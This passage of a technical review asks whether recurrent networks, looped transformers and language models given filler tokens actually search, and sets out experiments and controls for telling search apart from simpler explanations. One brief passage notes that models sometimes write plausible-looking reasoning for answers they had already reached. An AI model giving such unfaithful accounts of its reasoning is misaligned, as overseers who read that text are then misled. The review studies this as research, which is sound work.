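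Researchers also looked for hidden steps in how Huginn solves problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an intermediate state to rank the possible next tokens. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should rank highly before the final answer does. In 67 problems that Huginn solved, both reached high ranks together within the first few repeats. Around the sixth repeat, the two often swapped places, which might mean that the model was revising its answer.

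This is weak evidence against hidden steps, because the readings depended heavily on where Lu and colleagues took them. After the block's fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while a second decoding method gave numbers from the same state. Lu and colleagues say that hidden reasoning may exist in a form their tools can't detect. Even a clear sequence of steps would not have been evidence of search, since computing (9 + 8) × 2 involves no alternatives to compare.

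More repeats can also sharply reduce accuracy. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, which proposed the four tests of useful depth, applied its measurements to Huginn in 2026. On questions about carrying in addition, accuracy was 0.31 with 4 repeats, 0.69 with 8, and 0.00 with 32 or more. On copying a digit, accuracy peaked at 2 repeats and had disappeared by 4. This is overthinking, but it began at or below the average training depth.

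With many repeats, Huginn gave the same wrong token for every question of a given type. It may have stopped processing the prompt as a question, rather than miscalculating the answer. The prompts contained no worked examples, unlike those in Lu and colleagues' GSM8K test, where accuracy stayed level. This difference could explain why accuracy collapsed in only one of the tests, but neither study checked.

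Researchers also disagree about whether Huginn's internal states settle. Geiping and colleagues report that many tokens converge to a fixed point, while others circle or drift. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* followed 2,585 tokens and found none that settled. The measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Geiping and colleagues plotted each state's distance from the state after 128 repeats, which has to be zero at the 128th repeat whether or not the state has stopped moving.

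Viakhirev and colleagues then trained a small add-on that pulls Huginn's states at 16 to 128 repeats towards its state at 8 repeats. Accuracy on digit copying at 128 repeats rose from 0% to 100% in all ten training runs. The add-on kept the extra repeats from doing harm, but no version of the model beat the best accuracy that the original reached with fewer repeats.

### Repeated layers that do reach deeper problems

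Smaller models with repeated layers do much better when their training requires it. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on invented facts that each link two entities by a relation. A question gives a starting entity and a list of relations to follow, and the model must name the entity at the end. For example, "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" has two hops. The prompt doesn't include the facts, so the model has to retrieve them from its weights.

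An ordinary transformer has trouble here because each layer has its own weights. If only an early layer stores the fact about the spouse, the model can't use it after a later layer has identified the performer. A model that repeats the same block can use any fact stored in that block at every repeat.

Kohli and colleagues trained models on questions of up to 12 hops. A model trained with eight repeats reached 19 hops when it ran for longer, and one trained with six reached 14. None of the models could go much beyond 12 hops with only the number of repeats used in training. They therefore needed extra computation to solve much harder problems, as was the case for long prefix-sum strings. After too many repeats, however, the models became less confident in the right answer, and feeding the input back in did not prevent this.

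One model took 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, then needed very few more steps to reach 19 hops. This suggests that it had found a general rule, which for this task can be as simple as looking up a fact and using the result to look up the next one. The question fixes which relation comes next, so the model never has to choose between paths. The procedure therefore shows both signs of search even though each step can be pure lookup.

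*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tests a model on a task with branches. Given a set of points joined by arrows, the model must decide whether one point can be reached from another. After training on paths of up to 5 hops, it was perfect at 8 hops when given enough computation steps, but did no better than chance at 10. A wider version answered 84% of the 10-hop questions correctly. An ordinary transformer with four times as many weights scored 77% at 6 hops and did no better than chance at 8 or more.

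The number of steps needed matched the number of hops exactly. With one step too few, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Chen had restricted attention so that each point could receive information only from its neighbours, so information about the starting point travels one arrow per step. Any method would therefore need one step per hop, including simply marking neighbours round by round, which never compares paths.

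That restriction also exposed a shortcut. When Chen trained the model by scoring its answer after every step instead of only the last, it got 65% to 69% of 12-hop questions right after a single step. No information about the path could have arrived by then, so the model must have been guessing from something else, such as the number of arrows in the graph. Trained this way, the wider version no longer solved 10-hop questions.

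Chen's other two tasks gave weaker evidence that repetition helps. On nested true-or-false expressions, the model was trained up to depth 8 and stayed above 90% accuracy at depth 14, but an ordinary transformer with 6.4 times as many weights did slightly better on the harder expressions. On shuffled sentences about family relations, the model's accuracy fell to about 66% just beyond the training range and was near chance by depth 9.

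Kohli's and Chen's models learned a single task in which harder questions needed more steps. Huginn learned from general text, where most predictions may need little depth. This may not explain the difference, because Viakhirev and colleagues tried to train Huginn directly on following a chain of pointers, and it never did better than chance.

### Tokens that carry no content

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in early tests of filler tokens, commercial models gained nothing when researchers replaced their written reasoning with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and colleagues, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only with special training and on tasks whose parts can be worked out in parallel.

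More recent models can use extra tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested this on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. Greenblatt gave each model ten solved examples and required it to answer immediately. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. In another, the problem appeared five times.

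| Model | Immediate answer | With filler | With the problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

The gains for the Claude Opus and Gemini models are far too large to be due to chance, while GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gained nothing. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably, improving by 2.7 points when the problem was repeated. On generated arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 gained about 12 points from filler tokens. Gemini 3 Pro gained 15 points on those problems when they were repeated but lost 21 with filler.

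A reader suggested that announcing "extra space to process the problem" in the prompt might simply make the model try harder. Greenblatt tested this by keeping the announcement but leaving out the filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, almost the same as with neither. The gain from filler numbers remained when they were described in the prompt as distractors instead. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

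A follow-up with 13 models found gains of up to 13 points on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compared 17 kinds of filler and found that the best kind depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples. For Qwen3 235B on multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt most with no worked examples helped most with ten.

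In one of their controls, they blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information about the question. Filler still improved performance on multiplication without examples, so in that case it must have helped in some way other than extra work on the problem, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

Training models to use filler tokens has given mixed results. Baherwani and colleagues tried two training methods on Qwen3 235B, but neither produced a lasting benefit from filler. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success training a model to use fixed blocks of filler tokens as a workspace.

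### What the filler positions compute

*Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, an essay on the 2024 result, argues that people overestimated the result's importance because filler adds only parallel computation. This is true, but parallel computation can sometimes replace sequential computation. Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes only 4 rounds, though the first round requires eight additions at once. Greenblatt notes that filler can therefore help with very sequential problems, even though it can't raise the limit that the number of layers sets on sequential steps.

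A model could also do one kind of search in parallel, by evaluating ten candidate answers at ten positions in the same number of layers as it needs for one, then picking the best. A commenter on Greenblatt's results suggested something similar, that the model might try different approaches at different positions and benefit from having several attempts. Greenblatt's post had explained the results by proposing that models can partly decide what to think about, but he agreed that the data allow other explanations.

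Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Using the logit lens, they found the first number in the early filler positions, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were usually still present, so it had retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

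To check that the model uses these states, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They replaced the filler states for one question with those for the other, changing nothing else. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On these tasks, filler placed before the question did not help, which is further evidence that the model uses the filler positions to work on the question itself.

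The largest gains were on chained equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. For instance, if a = 51 and b = 2a − 21, computing 3b − 79 gives the intermediate values 102, 81 and 243, and then the answer, 164. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With filler, they followed the same layer order but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

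The filler therefore seems to give the model more room for the calculation it would have attempted anyway, rather than allowing a longer one. The contents decoded from the filler were parts of a single calculation, with no sign of rival answers. But each of these questions has one obvious method, so rival answers were unlikely to appear. Competition problems offer more approaches to try, but Brauer and colleagues did not decode the filler on those. The model may still search at the filler positions on competition problems, but the gain in accuracy is not evidence that it does.

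### Search in the text

Written reasoning helps far more than filler. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens before answering, and 51% with filler. Part of the reason is that writing allows a longer chain of steps. The text also serves as a memory, so the model can return to an earlier point and try something else.

For the four Sudoku cells in the previous section, a model could write out the whole search in a form a reader could follow. It would try the 3, trace its consequences to a contradiction, and then choose the 4.

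Each sentence in the text a language model writes before its answer needs only one simple inference from the sentences before it. A network that never compared alternatives within a single pass could still write this text, just as someone who can apply only one rule at a time can solve a hard puzzle with pencil and paper. If accuracy rises as the text gets longer, this may be because the model has room to write out more candidates. The gain then shows that the model searches with the help of its text, but not whether its layers can search without it.

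The text can also look like search when it is not. Baherwani and colleagues cite work showing that models sometimes write plausible reasons for an answer they had already reached, and other work in which the final answer could be read from a model's internal state long before it appeared in the text. In such cases, a passage that seems to weigh alternatives may have no effect on the answer, which it must have to count as search.

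Longer written reasoning does not always improve accuracy. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* tested three open models with about 7 billion weights on different budgets for written reasoning. As the budget grew, accuracy on some tasks fell from 82% to zero for a model trained to reason, and from 100% to 47% for one without that training.

### Tower of Hanoi and the length of a solution

Researchers disagreed in 2025 about what it means for a puzzle to be hard. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models that write out long reasoning on four puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disc on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small stacks and fell to zero for larger ones. Near that point, the models also began to write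 less, although they had not reached their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as signs of a basic limit on how well such models reason.

With n discs, the shortest solution has

2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. But finding those moves takes no search. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, there is only one legal way to move a different disc. Each extra disc doubles the length of the solution without adding a single choice.

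A model that follows this rule can still fail suddenly as the stack grows. If it makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent, it completes the puzzle with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1).

If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the shortest solution without a mistake is 97% for five discs, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The chance falls because there are more moves to get right, not because later moves are harder, though the drop can look like a limit on planning.

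One result from Shojaee and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, so that the models did not have to discover a method, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of discs as without it. The models must then have failed largely because they could not carry out the steps reliably or did not write them all out. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the full list of moves for large stacks could exceed the models' output limits. When asked instead for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 discs, several models produced a correct one.

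Some of the River Crossing puzzles in the study were also impossible, according to the reply. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under a rule about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so a model's failure on those puzzles is not evidence about its ability to search.

The solvable River Crossing puzzles make a better comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, but it failed on a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and only 11 moves. Many of the natural crossings break the puzzle's rule, and some people have to go back before everyone can get across, so a solver without a known method has to try alternatives and reject them. The shorter solution may well have required more search. Shojaee and colleagues suggested another reason,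 that River Crossing puzzles of that size may be rare in training text, while Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise.

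## How the same gains arise without search, and tests that tell them apart

A model that solves more puzzles when it runs for longer may be searching, or it may just be carrying out more steps of a fixed method, like the rule for solving Tower of Hanoi. The gain may also have little to do with the puzzle, for example if the network's memory needs time to settle or if researchers picked the best of several results. These explanations lead to different predictions, and published experiments have ruled out some of them in particular cases.

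### A memory that starts out blank

A recurrent network's memory usually starts as all zeros. This is quite different from the memory states it works with later, so its first outputs may be poor on any problem. If a few extra steps bring the memory into its normal range, accuracy will rise even though the network hasn't used those steps to work on the problem.

Researchers know this warm-up effect from training. Some game-playing agents learn from short excerpts of earlier play, which can start mid-game, when the memory should no longer be blank. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* studied what happens when the memory at the start of an excerpt is wrong or out of date. According to *PIRLNav* (2023), it found that starting with the memory set to zeros worked well in Atari games, where the screen shows almost everything, but prevented networks from learning long-term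 dependencies in environments that rely more on memory.

One remedy is burn-in, in which the network processes the first part of an excerpt only to fill its memory, then trains on the rest. According to *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019), burn-in helps because the first few outputs after starting with an empty memory are highly inaccurate and would otherwise cause destructive changes to the weights.

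Schiller, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance*, apply the same idea to forecasting and to modelling physical systems. Their training score leaves out the first m of N outputs:

L = (1/(N − m)) Σ ‖yⱼ − dⱼ‖², summed over j from m + 1 to N,

where yⱼ is the network's output and dⱼ the correct value. In some cases, a well-chosen m reduced the prediction error by more than 60%, so start-up effects can be large.

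Warm-up could explain some of the Sokoban results. Suppose each tick cuts the memory's distance from its normal range to 70% of what it was. DRC(9,1) runs one tick before its first move, so 70% of the original distance remains. DRC(1,9) runs nine, so only 4% remains. If warm-up caused the gains, DRC(9,1) should gain more from waiting, and it did. But any procedure that needs several rounds would also give DRC(9,1) the larger gain.

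Other results are harder to explain by warm-up. Warm-up should take about as long on every level, but for DRC(3,3), the levels that needed more thinking steps had longer solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how well a probe could read the agent's future pushes when the agent began to walk in a circle. On hard levels, the probe scored 51 out of 100 at these moments and 68 at the same time steps in other levels. The memory had run for the same number of steps in both cases, so the difference must come from the levels.

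They also trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more often, while the total number of steps in cycles stayed about the same. This supports the idea that the cycles give the agents time, but agents that only needed to warm up would wait on every level.

In a more direct test on mazes, Bansal and colleagues' network took longer to solve a maze when it started from its final state on a different maze than when it started normally. Warm-up therefore does not explain why that network needs its iterations.

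### Guessing more than once

If each independent guess is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent guess has probability p = 0.1 of solving a puzzle, the chance of having solved it is 10% after one guess, 65% after ten and 96% after thirty. On a harder puzzle with p = 0.02, the chance after thirty guesses is only 45%. Reaching 90% takes 22 guesses on the first puzzle and 114 on the second. Repeated guessing can therefore make accuracy rise with extra computation and make harder puzzles take more steps.

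These figures assume that something recognises the right guess. If nothing does, a network that makes a new guess at every step has a 10% chance of being right at any given step, however long it runs. Adding a check turns the procedure into a crude search, because it now generates candidates, evaluates them and selects one. It also matters where the check takes place.

Repeated guessing counts as search by the network only if the network itself keeps good guesses and drops bad ones. If researchers count a puzzle as solved whenever the right answer appears at any step, they are using their answer key to pick out the good guess. This would give *DART*'s chess network credit for many correct moves that it found and then lost. If an outside program keeps the most confident answer, as in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, that program does part of the search.

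A more organised search also avoids repeating candidates it has rejected. With ten equally likely candidates, such a search always finds the answer within ten tries, while random guesses that are each checked but may repeat find it 65% of the time. If a network's accuracy rises faster than the guessing formula predicts, its attempts are not independent guesses.

The agent plays each Sokoban level once, so waiting would replace its attempt with another rather than add a second. The three-to-one ratio of newly solved to newly failed levels is already evidence against random replacement. In the same comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent solved half of all levels with the same total reward whether it waited or not, so waiting does not simply randomize its play.

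### Averaging out noise

Extra steps can also help by averaging out noise. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and each step produces an independent noisy reading with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single reading is positive 69% of the time. The average of four readings is positive 84% of the time, and the average of sixteen 98%. Accuracy rises with the number of steps, even though the procedure never proposes an answer and rejects it.

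Averaging requires noise that changes from one step to the next. A Sokoban agent that waits sees the same board each time, and its weights are fixed, so it has no new noise to average unless its internal state fluctuates on its own. Averaging is more plausible where researchers add randomness, as in Etcheverry and colleagues' cellular automata, or where they combine separate runs, as Ren and Liu did when they took a vote among HRM's answers to nine versions of a Sudoku.

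Voting and checking have very different effects when most guesses are wrong. If each of nine independent guesses at a yes-or-no question is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, but a perfect check would find a right answer among them 99% of the time. A gain on puzzles that a network usually gets wrong is therefore hard to attribute to voting, unless the wrong guesses are so scattered that the right answer is still the most common.

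Waiting can also help an agent that chooses its moves partly at random. If waiting raises the probability of the move that was already most likely, the agent will make fewer random mistakes without having improved its plan. Researchers can rule this out by having the agent always play its most likely move.

### Larger inputs and shared weights

Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, so part of a network's ability to handle larger puzzles comes from its design. A filter that outlines walls works as well on a 99×99 maze as on a 9×9 one, in a single pass and without search.

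Shared weights make extrapolation possible but do not provide a method for solving the puzzle. Bansal and colleagues' feedforward networks applied the same filters everywhere, yet solved none of the 59×59 mazes. In Sokoban, a network that extends routes the same way around every box should have little trouble with three extra boxes, which may partly explain why DRC(3,3)'s performance fell only slightly. But DRC(1,1) also shares its weights across the board, and its performance fell far more, so weight sharing can't explain the difference between them.

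To find out how much weight sharing across positions contributes to the gains, researchers can compare a recurrent network with a feedforward one that shares weights in the same way. They can also use problems that become deeper without becoming larger, where weight sharing gives no obvious advantage.

### Choosing the best depth afterwards

Researchers often run a network for different numbers of steps and report the best result. If they choose the number of steps using the same puzzles they use to measure accuracy, luck alone can produce a gain.

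Suppose a collection contains ten borderline levels, each of which an agent solves half the time, and extra steps only change which ones it solves. The agent solves an average of five of the ten with any one setting, and 7.2 with the best of eight settings. In a collection of 52 levels, that difference is an apparent gain of about four percentage points from steps that do nothing useful. The 7.7-point gain in the Yoshio Automatic collection, which also has 52 levels, is larger, but luck could account for so much of it that it is only weak evidence that the extra steps help.

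Picking the best-scoring wait time inflates the result very little when the test set is large. With 50,000 medium levels, the chance error in the solve rate is about 0.2 points, so picking the best setting from no wait to sixteen steps could add only a few tenths of a point, which cannot explain a gain of 4.7 points.

*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* reports accuracy both at the training depth and at the best of five depths. It uses 256 test puzzles per difficulty level, so a network near 34% accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. Choosing the best of five unrelated results would add about 3.4 points on average by chance alone. The Sudoku network's accuracy rose by 15 points, so most of that gain is probably real. To avoid this problem, researchers can choose the depth on one set of puzzles and measure accuracy on another, or publish the accuracy at every depth.

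### Is spreading out in every direction a search?

The hardest case to classify is parallel propagation, in which every position updates at once using information from its neighbours. This can find the best of very many routes without listing them, so whether it is search depends on what counts as comparing alternatives.

In the map below, an agent at A wants to reach the goal G. It can go through B, or take the longer way through C and D.

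```
A --- B --- G
|           |
C --------- D
```

A breadth-first wavefront starts at the goal, G. In round 1, it marks B and D, and each records that the mark came from G. In round 2, the mark passes from B to A and from D to C, and A records B as its next step. In round 3, the mark also reaches A from C, but A already has a next step, so its record doesn't change. The agent can then follow the records from A to G along the shortest route.

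Value iteration spreads numbers instead of marks. If the goal is worth 10 and each step costs 1, every position repeatedly computes

V(s) ← max [V(s′) − 1],

taking the largest value over its neighbours s′. B and D get 9 in round 1. A gets 8 through B in round 2, as C does through D. In round 3, going through C would be worth only 7 to A, so A keeps 8. Both methods choose the same route, but only value iteration compares what the two options are worth. In the wavefront, B wins because its mark arrives first.

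There is a good argument that both are search. A program that visited the squares one at a time would be running ordinary breadth-first search, and updating them simultaneously saves time without changing which alternatives the method covers. A maze with ten two-sided loops in a row has 1,024 routes from end to end. A wavefront explores both sides of every loop and leaves a record of one shortest route.

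Bush and colleagues similarly judge that their Sokoban agent's method resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states lead to which, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing a plan at the end. In a wavefront, the states are squares, the model is which squares are adjacent, the rule is to explore everything at the edge, and arrival time takes the place of a value.

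The opposing argument is that a wavefront is not search because it never proposes routes and compares them. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit first by the shortest way, without comparing routes. A network that only has to decide whether two points are connected can do so by marking any square that has a marked neighbour. If that counted as search, so would most computations that pass information from neighbour to neighbour, including the running bit for prefix sums. The term would then do little to distinguish networks that weigh up options from those that don't.

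It seems best to distinguish search from other computation by what an update discards. Value iteration counts as search because it compares partial plans and drops the worse one. Marking connected squares doesn't count, since it involves no such comparison. The wavefront that finds a route is a borderline case because it selects among alternatives, but only by which arrives first. Calling it search is reasonable when earlier arrival reliably means a better route.

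Researchers can tell the two methods apart by giving some squares a larger penalty. Suppose that stepping onto B carries a penalty of 4 instead of 1. The route through B then has a total penalty of 5, and the route through C and D has a total of 3. In value iteration, A first gets a value of 5 through B and then changes to 7 through C. The plain wavefront still chooses B, because B's mark arrives first. The Sokoban network seems closer to the wavefront, since Taufeeque and colleagues made it choose a longer route by starting that route nearly complete.

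Some networks find valid routes through mazes with loops without using a correct wavefront. In one example from Knutson and colleagues, IT-Net marked a valid route of length 11 through a maze, but a correct wavefront would have found the shortest route, which had length 8.

Propagation over squares also has limits as an explanation of the Sokoban results. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with a value iteration network, whose design mirrors the calculation above. They first used 32×32 grids where the agent only had to walk around obstacles to a goal. After a million training steps, the value iteration network solved 80% of these grids and DRC(3,3) solved 30%. After ten million, the figures were 97% and 99%. In Sokoban, however, the value iteration network solved only 56% of levels after a billion steps, while DRC(3,3) solved 99%.

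A likely reason is that a walker's position is a single square, while a Sokoban position also includes the location of every box. On an open 8×8 area, four boxes and a player can stand in about 38 million different arrangements. One value per square cannot represent them, and the DRC's memory is far too small to hold a value for each. The DRC instead extends routes for individual boxes, so it must handle conflicts between boxes in some other way. It does not always succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level where the agent pushes one box onto a target, removes it to make room for another, and repeats this indefinitely.

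### Counting false branches

A test of whether a network examines alternatives one at a time should vary the number of plausible false branches while keeping the solution length fixed. Suppose every maze has a 12-step solution path, and some squares on the path also open onto a single dead-end corridor. At each of these forks, the two ways look equally promising.

A serial searcher picks a way at random, follows it to the end, and returns to the fork if it was wrong. If returning takes no time, b false branches of d squares each add bd/2 steps on average, for a total of

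12 + bd/2.

A wavefront needs 12 rounds to cross the maze, because it enters the false branches at the same time as it advances along the path. Dead-end filling closes all the branches at once, so it needs d rounds regardless of how many branches there are.

| False branches | Squares in each | Serial search | Wavefront | Dead-end filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 3 |
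| 4 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 6 |

Comparing the mazes with four long branches to those with eight short ones is especially useful, because both kinds contain 24 false squares. A serial searcher should take equally long on both, while dead-end filling should take twice as long on the mazes with long branches. A network that had trouble only with extra openings would be slower with eight branches than with four, whatever their length.

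The false branches should begin by heading towards the goal, because a network that searches with a good rule of thumb would ignore corridors that lead away from it. Researchers also need to record the step at which the answer becomes correct and stays correct, since a guess at the first step could be right by luck.

If the number of steps rises with both the number and the length of the branches, that is good evidence of serial search. A flat result would count against serial search, but it would not distinguish a network that compared all the branches in parallel from one that spread marks and compared nothing.

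Existing experiments only come close to this test. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared thinking steps with the number of positions A\* expanded, but both solution length and branching varied across their levels. In the connected-points task from *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, only the distance to the farthest point grows while the share of connected points stays constant, which is nearly the reverse of the branching test. That task can show whether a network handles more rounds, but not whether false branches slow it down.

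The mechanism inside the Sokoban network suggests a more specific test. The network tends to extend routes in a straight line, so it should take longer when the false branch continues straight and the true route turns, because it has to prune the straight branch first. If the true route continues straight and the false branch turns, there should be little or no delay. This difference would show that the network explores some alternatives one after another, even though it extends many routes in parallel.

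### Changing what the extra steps contain

Other tests keep the same number of extra steps but change what the network can do with them. In the Sokoban replication, six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Researchers could show the agent a different level during those six steps and then switch to the real one. If warm-up caused the whole gain, the agent would still solve about 81% of the levels. If the gain came from work on the real level, the rate would fall to about 77%, or lower if routes left over from the other level misled the agent.

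To avoid leftover routes, researchers could instead skip the wait and start the memory at its average value after six steps on many other levels. The memory would then be warmed up but contain nothing about the current level. Taufeeque and colleagues did something similar for another purpose, separately replacing each of the two parts of the DRC's memory with its average value at the start of every move. Replacing one part lowered performance by 21%, and replacing the other left the agent unable to solve any level. The agent evidently needs information about the specific level, but this does not show how much of the gain from waiting depends on that information.

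Similar controls for language models gave mixed results. Filler with no access to the question still helped in one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, but not in Brauer and colleagues' tests. The same kind of extra computation can therefore help for different reasons on different tasks.

A basic check is to erase the memory after the thinking steps, which should remove the gain because only the memory carries it forward. If the gain remains, something else about the test must have changed. Erasing selected parts of the memory would also show which stored information matters. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what 37 randomly chosen path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 41.3%, about four times as much as when they erased the same number of other channels.

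A stronger test of whether the network compares routes would cut the connections through which routes for the same box suppress each other, then remeasure how much waiting helps. If the gain disappeared, competition between routes would probably be part of the cause. If the gain remained, the extra steps would mainly be helping the network extend routes. The altered network might play worse, so the test should compare its score after waiting with its own score without waiting.

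The last control is a task with no alternatives to search. For Sokoban, this could be long corridors with one box and only one sensible way to push it. These levels should match ordinary ones in solution length and in how often the agent solves them without extra thinking steps. Suppose six thinking steps raised the solve rate from 60% to 70% in the corridors and from 60% to 72% on levels with real choices. Most of the gain could then come from building a route, and at most a small part from choosing between routes. If the corridors showed no gain, comparing routes would be a much better explanation.

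### Which explanations remain

The table shows how these explanations apply to the main cases. An explanation marked "ruled out" cannot account for most of the gain, though it may still account for some of it.

| Explanation | Prefix sums | DT-Net on mazes | Sokoban DRC | HRM on Sudoku | Filler in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, or a similar effect unrelated to the problem | Ruled out | Ruled out | Unlikely | Unlikely | Present on one task, unlikely on others |
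| Repeated guessing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Random reshuffling ruled out | Open | Open |
| Averaging out noise | Ruled out | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely for voting, unlikely in a single run | Open |
| Weight sharing alone | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open for extra boxes | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Choosing the best depth | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out on medium levels, open on small collections | Unlikely | Unlikely for the largest gains |
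| Repeated steps that compare no alternatives | Likely | Likely | Open | Open | Likely on arithmetic |

For prefix sums, the distance that information has to travel rules out most of the alternatives. HRM's accuracy often jumps at different times on different Sudokus, which does not look like a warm-up of fixed length. The Sokoban network does compare routes, but nobody has measured how much of the gain from waiting depends on that comparison, so its entry in the last row is open.

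Invented numbers illustrate how much the branching test could add. Suppose 80% of searching networks and 70% of non-searching iterative networks gain from extra steps. Observing a gain then multiplies the odds of search by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises a 50% probability of search to 53%.

Now suppose that 50% of searching networks slow down when false branches are longer and more numerous, while the other half compare branches in parallel and don't slow down. Suppose also that only 5% of non-searching networks slow down. If the two results are independent within each group, observing a slowdown multiplies the odds that the network is searching by another 10 and raises the probability to 92%. Observing no slowdown multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95 and lowers the probability to 38%.
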